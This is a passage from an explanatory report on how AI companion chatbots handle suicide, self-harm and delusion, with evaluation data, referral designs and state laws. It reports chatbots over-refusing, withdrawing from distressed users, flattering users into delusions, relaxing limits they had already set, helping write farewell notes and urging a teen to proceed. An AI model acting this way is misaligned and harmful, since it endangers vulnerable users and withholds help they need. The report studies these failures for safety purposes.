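People often describe any cautious reply as a refusal, which hides some important differences.

| Term | What the companion does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines a request | A user in despair asks how to end their life, and the companion will not say |
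| Over-refusal | Declines a request that was appropriate to answer | A student asks how suicide prevention programmes work and gets only a helpline number |
| Safe completion | Answers the safe part and withholds the rest | A user with an eating disorder asks for a very low-calorie diet, and the companion helps plan regular meals without giving calorie figures |
| Supportive engagement | Stays with the person and responds to what they said | A man writes that he hopes he won't wake up, and the companion asks whether he is thinking of killing himself |
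| Withdrawal | Ends or empties the conversation because of what the person disclosed | The same man gets a helpline number and a statement that the companion can't discuss this |

A companion can refuse a request and still support the user. For example, it can withhold information about methods and, in the same message, ask the user what happened today. Withdrawing is a different decision, because the user then loses the conversation as well as the information.

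Safe completion is the hardest of these because the safe and harmful parts of an answer may be closely related. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a recurring fault in replies about drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one test, it declined to give an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer.

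Anthropic marked such replies as failures even when they discouraged drug use, and says it grades conservatively on purpose. A drug worker might well give the same advice to someone who is going to inject anyway, but the worker can see who is asking. A chatbot that keeps writing after it has refused also has more chances to supply the information it withheld. Anthropic found a related weakness in Claude Opus 5, whose replies in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than desirable.

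### How developers train the replies

Developers first have to decide what a good reply is. Anthropic uses both people's feedback on how Claude should act and examples that it generates from its own idea of Claude's character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should and should not do in sensitive conversations.

The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and the training process rewards the appropriate ones. Suppose the model produces three replies to the test message "I hope I don't wake up tomorrow". One gives a helpline number, another says that everyone feels like that sometimes, and the third acknowledges the pain and asks about suicidal thoughts. If the third receives the highest reward, training makes the model more likely to produce similar replies. After many adjustments, the model should also respond well to messages that nobody wrote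 in advance.

The method depends on good grading. If graders prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. If they see only the first reply to a disclosure, the model gets little training on replies later in the conversation.

Shortly before launch, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping. The company then added an instruction to Claude.ai's system prompt not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user does. Anthropic had already instructed Claude in the prompt not to suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort, and to avoid precise diet figures when a user shows signs of disordered eating.

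Anthropic had used the same remedy for the previous models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose replies about suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. Updates to the Claude.ai prompt largely dealt with the problem. This is a sensible way to protect Claude.ai's users quickly, but the weakness remains in the model, which other companies use without that prompt.

### Why good single replies do not make a good conversation

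The results for Fable 5.1 show how much difference the system prompt makes. Anthropic tested the model with no system prompt through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses, then repeated the tests with the Claude.ai prompt.

| Suicide and self-harm test | No system prompt | With the Claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single messages that pose a potential risk | 99.3% (± 0.3) | 100% |
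| Refusals of harmless single messages | 0% | 0.45% (± 0.3) |
| Conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The first two rows suggest that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness has almost disappeared for single messages. These tests covered seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, which is more than most research on crisis detection covers. But the third row is closer to what happens on a companion app, and in that test the bare model failed in two out of five conversations.

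Part of the gap arises because a conversation passes only if the whole of it is appropriate. If 0.7% of replies were bad and the errors were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have an 87% chance of containing no bad replies, so most of the drop to 60% would remain unexplained. The conversations are also harder, because an internal expert designs a user with particular aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. "Appropriate" is a stricter standard than "harmless" too, since a reply that contains no dangerous information can still make a frightened person less willing to seek help.

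Anthropic's reviewers report that, across the subjects they examined, the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In conversations about self-harm, it sometimes endorsed users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. The same messages also discouraged self-harm and directed users to other people.

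The reviewers also noticed improvements in Fable 5.1 over Mythos 5. It was more likely to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts and to distinguish those thoughts from urges towards non-suicidal self-injury. It also did not promise that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services.

The margins of error are wide. If they are 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points implies a test of only about 50 conversations. Other recent Claude models scored between 54% and 69% without a prompt, which is too close together to tell which is best. The improvement from 60% to 94%, however, is much too large to be chance.

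The new score is lower than the 86% Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in late 2025, also without a system prompt. The drop could come from a harder test, a weaker model or both, because Anthropic changes its tests between releases and does not list Opus 4.5 in the new comparison. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model that followed Fable 5.1 in November.

### What this means for companions built on the bare model

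A company that builds a companion on Fable 5.1 gets the model in the left-hand column. Its users will not necessarily see a 40% failure rate, because every companion has a system prompt, which could raise or lower that rate. Instructions to ask about suicidal thoughts and not to praise self-harm would probably help, but instructions to be an adoring boyfriend who never lectures probably would not.

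Anthropic urges outside developers to add safeguards comparable to its own, and it publishes the Claude.ai prompts, so a small company could easily copy the relevant passages. Those passages may not work as well when the prompt also contains a long description of a romantic character. Anthropic reports in its notes on both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 that a fictional or academic framing can make the model more willing to comply with a harmful request. The company that writes the character therefore has to repeat the long test conversations with the character in place.

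Checking only a companion character's first reply can miss unsafe advice it gives later. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes an investigation in which a tester posed as a user taking antidepressants. The characters at first discouraged the user from stopping abruptly. Later, two of them supported tapering off the drug under the chatbot's own supervision and wrote personalised schedules, and one encouraged the user to disregard their doctor.

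A company also can't test a model on one danger and assume it handles the others as well. Without a prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm, but to 95.7% of those about disordered eating, a failure rate about six times as high. In longer conversations about restricting food, the model still tended to calculate figures such as calorie estimates, usually to persuade the user to eat more. But a person with an eating disorder may treat any number as a target to beat.

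### Help and harm in the same reply

The broadest independent evidence comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. In August 2026 it published an evaluation of 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed to be difficult, and generated more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models. Automated judges then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours.

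More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviours. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are exploratory, and it is less clear whether they do harm. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats, but not the chats themselves, to make the simulated users more lifelike.

Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in these tests, and they more often helped users connect with other people. They also reinforced delusions and mania much less. The newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A developer who chooses a recent model for safety could therefore still end up with one that reinforces delusions in about a third of such conversations.

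Many of the remaining problems arose when the model treated the user's situation as a task to complete. Recent models helped with stories about suicide even when the details suggested that users were writing about their own, and a few helped write farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios' *Study* (2026) about a friend who had been writing suicide fiction with Claude, including Claude's prediction of how Schwettmann would react.

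Transluce also found that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply the note without expressing concern. But an evaluator who checks only whether the reply mentions a helpline will still approve it, and a company could pass the same check by adding a helpline number to every message on the subject. The two behaviours need separate scores, and a good score on one should not cancel a bad score on the other.

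A companion could handle a request for a farewell letter better by first finding out what the letter is for. If the user is in a hospice and wants to leave their children something to keep, it should help, and a lecture on suicide would be cruel. If the user disclosed suicidal thoughts an hour ago, it should not write the letter and should talk with them about those thoughts instead. It is harder to know what to do when a user says only "it's just for a story". The companion could ask about the story and the writer, and help with the plot or characters without writing a finished note that someone could sign. This will annoy some novelists, but that seems acceptable if the companion refuses only to write the note and is still willing to discuss the subject.

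Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for safety work, found a similar pattern. When trained psychologists held longer conversations with the chatbots, the chatbots handled overt risk well but missed subtle or slowly building signs. Because psychologists held these conversations, Transluce's result is less likely to be a quirk of simulated users.

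Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the API. However, Anthropic's score rose by 34 points when it added its app's prompt. These results may both be right. Transluce scored 14 behaviours across several developers' models, whereas Anthropic used its own standard of an appropriate conversation. Anthropic also writes its prompt to correct faults that its own reviewers find, so the prompt should do better on Anthropic's test than on anyone else's. A company that copies the prompt should expect an improvement, but perhaps a smaller one.

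### The harm of pulling back

A system that stops talking whenever a user mentions suicide avoids the failures that Transluce counted, but hurts people in another way. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), a study by the US safety nonprofit UL Research Institutes and the therapist-training organization Sentio, examined the open model OLMo-2-32b. The model became more likely to withdraw from the conversation as simulated disclosures of suicide risk accumulated. Its responses also varied with the risk factor the user mentioned.

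The researchers warn that withdrawing from the conversation may discourage people from seeking further help or make them feel dismissed or abandoned. This is plausible, since someone who believes they are a burden and has finally said so could easily take "I can't continue this conversation" as confirmation. But the study measured the model's replies, not their effect on people, and the result comes from one model that is now old. The finding still matters for companions because small companies often build on open models and may not have the staff to retrain them.

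Earlier chatbots were sometimes too cautious. In 2025 the research organisation RAND put questions about suicide to several leading chatbots and found some reluctance to answer low-risk questions and inconsistent answers to intermediate-risk ones. According to PsyPost, a chatbot that declined to answer typically gave a generic message about talking to a friend, a professional or a hotline. ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number. Such a refusal would have left a student or a bereaved parent without the facts they asked for.

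The leading models now rarely refuse harmless requests, at least on the usual measure. Anthropic's late-2025 models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests about suicide and self-harm. But that measure can't detect withdrawal, because it covers only harmless requests, and the harmless-reply rate may not detect it either. A companion could answer ordinary questions normally but respond to every sign of despair with the same two-line message and a phone number. It would refuse no harmless request and give out no dangerous information, so it could score close to 100% on both tests. Only a test of whole conversations, with a standard that includes staying engaged, would show how badly it treats people.

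Some caution about staying engaged is reasonable. A companion that will talk about suicide at any hour may become the only one the user tells, as happened with Sophie Rottenberg and ChatGPT. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources, so continuing to talk is not enough by itself.

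However, the companion can handle this problem better by continuing to talk, without promising to always be there, than by withdrawing. Withdrawal ends the conversation in which it could have encouraged the user to tell someone else. Anthropic's reviewers looked for this distinction in conversations about disordered eating and found that Fable 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. Many companion products would have to give up a selling point to do the same.

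### Validating feelings without endorsing beliefs

An AI companion that stays engaged can also fail by agreeing with whatever the user says. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful to them. It may be harmless when the subject is a poem but can be dangerous when the user believes that their family is poisoning them.

Clinicians usually validate the feeling but not the belief. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbours have put microphones in the walls and I haven't slept for three days." A sycophantic companion helps look for the microphones. A blunt one says there are none, which it can't verify and which may end the conversation. A better companion says that three nights without sleep while feeling watched sounds frightening and exhausting, that it has no evidence of microphones, and that so little sleep can make anyone's fears harder to judge.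 It then asks whether the user feels safe and whether someone they trust could come over.

Acknowledging a user's feelings without endorsing their beliefs is harder than it seems, because many words for feelings also imply something about what happened. "You must feel so betrayed" implies that somebody betrayed the user, whereas "You must feel so frightened" acknowledges only the fear. A companion that mirrors the user's emotional language can therefore endorse a delusion while appearing only to sympathise.

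Fable 5.1's weaknesses on self-harm involve the same distinction. If a user says that a crisis line once sent the police to their door, the companion can acknowledge that this was humiliating without agreeing that calling for help always ends that way. The other weakness, suggesting that self-harm brings relief, is more debatable because it often does bring temporary relief, as dialectical behaviour therapy acknowledges. Denying this would contradict the user's experience and might lose their trust. Anthropic's caution is still understandable, since a therapist who acknowledges the relief then spends months teaching alternatives, while a user may remember only the chatbot's one sentence. The companion could say that it believes the user was in unbearable pain and wanted it to stop, which is true and does not recommend self-harm.

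Training a model to do this involves a trade-off between warmth and pushback. Anthropic describes two tests of its late-2025 models that gave very different impressions. In the first, one Claude model played out a worrying scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges, and another graded the replies. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Anthropic gave only these relative figures, not how often the newer models still failed.

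In the second test, Anthropic took real conversations between users and older Claude models and had the newer models continue them partway through. Changing course is difficult because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback. In testing, this pushback could feel excessive to users, and Anthropic had reduced it in Opus.

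The 10% does not mean that Opus was sycophantic in the other 90% of conversations, because Anthropic had not selected ones in which the older model behaved badly, and some may have needed little correction. In a similar test on conversations in which users had expressed mental health struggles, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%. A model can evidently learn to change direction when the danger is obvious, but this seems much harder to teach for conversations in which a user is drifting into a bad idea and enjoying the company.

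Long conversations do not have to make a model more agreeable. 404 Media describes a study in which a team from King's College London and City University of New York tested five models with an imaginary user who showed signs of delusion. The safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on, apparently treating the accumulating messages as evidence about the user.

A new companion model normally starts in the middle of existing conversations. When a company replaces the model behind a character, the new model receives the chat history as if it had written the character's replies, and those replies may include months of agreeing with everything the user said. Tests that use only new conversations would not show whether the new model continues this pattern. The company should also test it on old conversations, with the users' permission, including some in which the character should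 have disagreed weeks earlier.

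## Knowing when to refer, and handing over to people

A companion can't sit overnight with someone in danger, lock away a gun or treat their depression, however well it talks with them. Other people have to do those things, so the companion needs ways to bring them in. The table lists five, from least to most intrusive. A referral is more intrusive when more people learn about the user's distress and the user has less say in the decision.

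| Form of referral | What happens | Who learns of it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The companion asks whether the user could tell a friend or a doctor | Nobody, unless the user acts | The user |
| Helpline card | The app shows contact details for crisis services | Nobody, unless the user gets in touch | The user |
| Live transfer | The companion connects the user to a counsellor | The counsellor | The user, by accepting |
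| Alert | The company tells a chosen contact or a parent that it is concerned | A reviewer, then the contact or parent | The company, under an arrangement the user accepted earlier |
| Emergency services | The company gives the police or an ambulance service the user's details | Reviewers, responders and often relatives | The company |

Suggestions and cards are common, alerts are recent, and live transfers are largely missing. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the main developers in early 2026 and knew of none that connected suicidal users directly to human support or reported self-harm to the police.

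### What makes a handoff warm

In a warm handoff, the person making a referral introduces the patient directly to the new provider, as when a school counsellor phones a clinic with the student in the room, introduces them and passes over the phone. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs were significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. This is encouraging, but the research concerns referrals between care providers, so it is only indirect evidence about referrals by chatbots.

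The Goldberg-Huxley model also gives good reason to expect warm handoffs to work better. It describes the path to psychiatric care as a series of filters: recognition, disclosure, referral and access. People drop out at each one, and by some counts more than half of those with a mental health condition never seek treatment. A phone number only gets the user past the referral filter. They still have to decide to call, wait for an answer and explain everything again to a stranger.

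A companion could help with these steps even without a live transfer. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots might act like the "gatekeepers" in QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), who are ordinary people who learn to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and direct them to it. A helpline card does only the referring. A companion could also ask what puts the user off calling, help them write their first text to a crisis line, stay in the chat while they wait, and later ask whether they got through. A company could build all of this without an agreement with any crisis service.

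A live transfer would need such an agreement and enough counsellors. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in a hundred accepted a transfer, crisis lines around the world would receive 12,000 extra contacts a week from ChatGPT alone. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* already warns users that they may have to wait when demand is high. Unneeded transfers would therefore annoy users and make other callers wait longer.

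### How sure to be before referring

The earlier rule for proportionate responses, *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*), also gives a threshold for each form of referral. Here *p* is the probability that the user needs the referral, *B* is the harm from missing someone who needs it, and *C* is the harm from referring someone who doesn't. The ratios below are invented to show how the threshold rises with the harm from an unneeded referral.

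| Form of referral | *C* : *B* | Threshold | Unneeded referrals accepted for each needed one, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline card | 1 : 200 | about 0.5% | 200 |
| Alert to a chosen contact | 1 : 9 | 10% | 9 |
| Emergency services | 1 : 1 | 50% | 1 |

In the earlier example of a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 12% of the alarms were real. On these ratios, an alarm easily justifies a card and barely justifies an alert. If the company called the police each time, about seven in eight visits would be to people who were not at risk. A trained reviewer who reads the conversation can revise the probability to well above or below 12%, so human review makes sense before any alert.

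People disagree about *B* and *C*, partly because *B* depends on what a referral achieves. If only one in ten users who need a helpline contact it after seeing the card, the card does a tenth as much good as it would if they all did. The ratio of *C* to *B* then changes from 1:200 to 1:20, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to almost 5%. Developers don't know what fraction of these users contact the helpline, so they can't calculate the threshold even if they agree on the value of saving a life.

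*C* varies between people. A card briefly irritates most users, although the fifth card in one evening is more irritating than the first. An alert to a parent may comfort one teenager but expose another to the person they fear. A police visit is especially dangerous for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of violence from officers. Some of the harm also comes later, if users learn that confiding has consequences and stop doing it.

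The two errors also harm different people. A bereaved family may sue over a missed case, but a user who stops mentioning suicide because of an unneeded card is unlikely to. A company that considers only its own costs will tend to show too many cards. Any company that sets a threshold implicitly chooses a ratio between the two harms, and it could publish that ratio so that clinicians and people who have been suicidal could challenge it.

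### How often chatbots fail to refer

The finding Nix reported, that chatbots often spot distress without referring users to help, comes from a study by Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for them. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. They also finalised a weighted checklist for each conversation, usually starting from a language model's draft. Three language models then graded the replies, and the team checked a sample of their grades against clinicians' judgements.

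The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 82.5% of those for recognising the crisis. It met 70.3% of the criteria for directing the user to help and only 46% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the resource steps the clinicians wanted.

When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. In most of the failures, the guidance was incomplete or generic. Combined with the overall rate of missed steps, this means that a model that recognised the crisis offered no route to help at all in about 2% of conversations, and none in its final reply in about 6%. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) therefore misreads the missed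 steps as a failure to direct a suicidal user to a hotline in about 35% of conversations.

These lower figures exclude conversations in which the model did not fully recognise the crisis, about a third of the total. They also don't measure how well the model persuaded the user to accept help, which matters for someone reluctant to call. The low scores for calming the situation suggest that many replies gave a phone number but little else that would help in the moment.

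The grading rule may make some models look worse than they are, because it counted only the final reply. In 21% of the longer conversations with a missed step, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply. That could be a failure, or it could be a sensible way to avoid repeating a number the user had just seen. Longer replies also tended to score higher. The model with the most top scores wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model, and someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long.

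Rein and colleagues also showed each model a reply that met a criterion its own had failed, and asked which was the better message to send. The models usually chose their own. Of their explanations about missing crisis resources, 39% included an argument that leaving them out was right. The experiment can't show why the models left the resources out, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the models and the clinicians having different standards for when to refer. Developers could change the models' standard through training, once they had decided which standard was right.

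The models in this test were not playing characters, and companion apps may do worse. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* in which the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers dealing with self-harm, sexual assault or drug use in 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots. One chatbot told a supposedly suicidal teenager to go ahead. The general-purpose chatbots failed to refer the teenager to appropriate help in about a quarter of conversations. Companion chatbots did worse on all five measures, including referral and recognising when a professional should take over.

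The study averaged three conversations per chatbot, so it is better evidence about companions as a group than about any one product. It also did not compare the chatbots with human clinicians. The models have since changed, but in October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that ChatGPT's teen version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's testers considered warranted.

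Products designed for mental health are not necessarily safer. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. The researchers rated none of them adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. Six never suggested emergency care. Separate app features, such as crisis banners, can also fail. Moen's *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026) cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases of suicidal ideation.

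### Giving the right number

Of the 23 chatbots in the Scienceline report that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country. A Verge reporter found a similar problem when testing several general-purpose and companion chatbots. Character.AI, Claude and DeepSeek pointed to US crisis lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked for the reporter's location. Asking for a user's location is better than guessing it, but it gives someone in distress another task before they can get help.

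A language model that writes a phone number from memory can give one that is out of date, invented or for another country. The software can avoid this by looking the number up. ThroughLine, an organisation that maintains a worldwide directory of verified helplines, supplies the helplines in Claude's crisis banner, and Anthropic selects which ones to show based on the user's location. The directory lists phone, text and chat services, so a user who can't speak aloud at home can text or chat instead.

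Claude's banner also links to a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. The plan is a weaker version of one a patient would write in treatment, because no clinician asks follow-up questions. But it takes about five minutes and a user can complete it while waiting for a counsellor, so it is a useful addition to a phone number.

Anthropic says it would rather offer help that isn't needed than miss someone who could use it. Users can dismiss the banner, and it doesn't reappear for about two hours. This is a sensible way to keep *C* low while using a low threshold. However, a user whose state worsens within those two hours depends on Claude's replies.

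Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helpline or to Koko. This protects privacy, but the referral isn't a warm handoff, so the user has to start again with someone who knows nothing about them. A company could make this easier by helping the user write a short summary for the counsellor. The user would decide what it contained and whether to send it.

### Trusted Contact step by step

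OpenAI's Trusted Contact goes further by notifying another person. Suppose Dana, from the earlier memory example, wants her sister to know if Dana is ever in danger.

Dana adds her sister as her trusted contact in ChatGPT's settings. Each account can have one trusted contact, who must be an adult and accept the invitation within a week. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* recommends that Dana talk to her sister before sending the invitation. Either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

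Months later, automated monitoring flags one of Dana's conversations because she may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT then tells Dana that it may notify her sister, encourages her to contact her sister herself and suggests ways to start that conversation. According to OpenAI, if a user does not receive this notice, nobody reviews the conversation for an alert and the contact is not notified.

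A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the conversation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target. If they agree that the situation may be serious, Dana's sister receives an email, text or app notification. It says that Dana discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and asks her to check in. It includes no chat details, but links to advice on how to talk to Dana. It also says that the system may have misread the conversation, and that she isn't responsible for keeping Dana safe.

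These steps make an alert easier to justify. Because Dana chose the recipient, a false alarm would do less harm than one sent to her employer or an estranged father. The review makes a false alarm less likely. The notice gives Dana a chance to call her sister herself, which is probably the best outcome because she stays in control and her sister hears the story from her.

The notice also gives a user who doesn't want help time to avoid it. Dana could remove her sister from the settings, and OpenAI doesn't explain on its pages whether that would stop an alert already under review. Even if the alert is sent, the review could take an hour, and a text to someone who is asleep could then go unread until morning. OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service.

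Leaving out the chat details protects Dana's privacy, but her sister can't tell whether Dana wished not to wake up or described a plan for tonight. Her sister has to ask, which may be what Dana needs, but she might instead decide to wait until the weekend. OpenAI could let users choose in advance how much to share. Dana could then allow the message to mention a plan but never to quote her.

The feature's main weakness is that it can help only people who have someone to name and are willing to name them. Isolated people, who are at greater risk, may have nobody. Sophie Rottenberg, who according to NPR hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents and best friend, might not have named anyone. OpenAI's announcement and help page do not report how many people have enrolled or how many alerts were sent by mistake.

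Human review also requires strangers to read some of the most private things people write. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a much wider practice than review by the small safety team behind Trusted Contact. Users may not distinguish between the two, which gives them another reason to hold back.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a similar process for teenagers. The table compares it with Trusted Contact and with the banner that uses ThroughLine's directory.

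| | Claude's crisis banner | Trusted Contact | ChatGPT's parental alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting it up | Nobody has to do anything | An adult user invites someone, who accepts | A parent and a teenager link their accounts |
| Before the message | Software detects possible distress | Software flags the conversation, and a person reviews it | Software flags the conversation, and a person reviews it |
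| Who gets the message | The user | The user, then the contact | The parent, unless the parent has opted out |
| Content | Local helplines and a safety plan tool | A general statement that suicide came up | The information needed to protect the teenager |

Parents can do some things a helpline can't, such as staying with their child or removing medicines from the house. But a teenager who links accounts because a parent insists has much less choice than Dana, and the parent is notified if the teenager unlinks them. A parent may also be the cause of the distress. A teenager who is afraid of a parent would be safer with the option to name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

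OpenAI wrote that it would rather alert a parent when there is no real danger than stay silent, which implies a low threshold. In practice the threshold may be high. Tech Times UK reports that 450 test prompts on teen safety produced two alerts, though OpenAI disputes the findings. The Youth AI Safety Institute inferred from its tests that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a teenager's latest disclosure is. If so, a teenager who mentions suicide in their first conversation would be less likely to trigger an alert than one who has been struggling for weeks.

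Unreliable alerts also create a new danger, because parents who expect an alert may take silence as a sign that all is well and may ask their child fewer questions. Companies should therefore tell parents, next to the setting that turns alerts on, how often the system missed serious disclosures in testing.

### Police and involuntary treatment

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT*. OpenAI was then still working out the process. In August 2025, its general policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private.

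Threats to other people are different, because OpenAI refers some of them to law enforcement. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the total for a single quarter. The report concerns violence, so it is not evidence that OpenAI has started sending police to suicidal users. OpenAI did not say how many serious threats it found, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is a large share of them.

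Even a mild referral can fail if the user fears the police or involuntary treatment. Crisis lines sometimes call emergency services when they judge that someone is in imminent danger. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that some people avoid helplines because a call might lead to an involuntary psychiatric hold. If a user gives this reason for not calling, the concern is reasonable, and repeating the phone number does not address it.

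A companion should explain honestly what might happen when a user calls a helpline. On its help page, Anthropic tells users that these conversations are generally confidential, that the main exception is an immediate and serious risk to safety, and that even then responders will typically try to work with the person first. It also suggests asking the helpline about its policy at the start of the call. A companion should not promise that the police will never come, even if that might persuade more people to call, because it would betray those for whom the promise proved false.

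Contacting emergency services without the user's agreement may still be justified in some cases. If a user writes that they have already taken an overdose and then stops replying, they very probably need help, and a delay could be fatal. A company could reserve this step for cases where a trained reviewer believes a suicide attempt is under way or imminent and the user can't be persuaded to call for help. The company would also need to know the user's location, which may differ from the account's billing address.

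### What California and New York require

According to Moen, two state laws now require a crisis protocol. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many of these referrals they made.

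New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Under both laws, the required referral can be a notice in the chat. Neither law as enacted requires a live transfer, an alert to another person or a check that the user reached help.

This is a reasonable minimum, since a company can show a notice without knowing who the user is or keeping months of records. But California's count of referrals could be misleading, because a company that showed a hotline notice after every sad message would report many more than one that waited, asked a question and helped the user call. The first company would appear more diligent even if fewer of its users got help.

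### Whether users follow through

Studies of referral mostly measure what the chatbot wrote, because almost nothing is known about what users did next. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit that supports people by text message, has said it is unclear who follows through on referrals and whether the handoff works. Without this information, a company that shows a referral card a million times a week can't tell whether the card saves many lives or mainly gets users into the habit of closing it.

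A hotline message sent automatically at the first mention of despair reaches people early, including those who would have left before a longer conversation. It may also feel like a dismissal, particularly if the companion then refuses to say anything else. A companion that first asks what happened may earn enough trust for the user to accept a referral, or it may lose the chance to make one. Data on whether users follow through on referrals could show which happens more often.

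A crisis line could ask people how they found it, and a company could count how many users open the link on a card. Users who open the link may not talk to anyone, so the companion could also ask the next day whether they got through and whether it helped. To compare approaches, the company could randomly assign some users to see the card immediately and others to see it after one or two supportive questions. Everyone would still be offered help, and an ethics board could exclude users who appeared to be in immediate danger.

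The companion should also respond well when a user refuses a referral. Voss cites testing by the company Vals AI in which popular chatbots sometimes agreed with simulated teenagers who rejected crisis support. Agreeing ends the attempt to get the user help, and repeating the helpline number ignores what they said. It is better to ask why calling is difficult and offer an option that avoids the problem. Someone who can't face a phone call may be willing to text, and someone who distrusts helplines may accept the companion's help writing to a friend.

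## Tracking a user's wellbeing over time

Most people who use a companion never have a crisis that calls for a referral, but the companion may still leave them lonelier or less able to cope. To find out, a company has to track its users' wellbeing over weeks and months. It also has to define wellbeing, because several things that are easy to measure can be mistaken for it.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define wellbeing by long-term functioning and life outcomes rather than momentary feelings. For example, an athlete may be in pain during training that is good for them, and a smoker may enjoy a habit they wish they didn't have.

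| Term | What it describes | A user who does well on this but badly on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | How well someone's life is going over weeks and months | A new father finds his life deeply worthwhile but is tired and irritable most evenings (low mood) |
| Mood | How someone feels now | A man cheers up in every chat while his depression gets worse (symptoms) |
| Symptoms | Signs of a disorder, such as hopelessness or poor sleep | A widow has no signs of depression but sees nobody all week and wishes she did (low wellbeing) |
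| Satisfaction | What someone thinks of the companion | A student gives five stars to a companion that accepts all her excuses, and is failing her course (low wellbeing) |
| Engagement | How much someone uses the companion | A woman chats for three hours a night and enjoys it less each week (low satisfaction) |

A company that only compares a user's mood before and after each chat can miss negative changes that emerge over several days. In *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, participants reported their mood with emojis, and it tended to rise over each day's chats. Over seven days, however, the groups diverged, and the strongest negative change was in a group that had not been the most distressed at the start.

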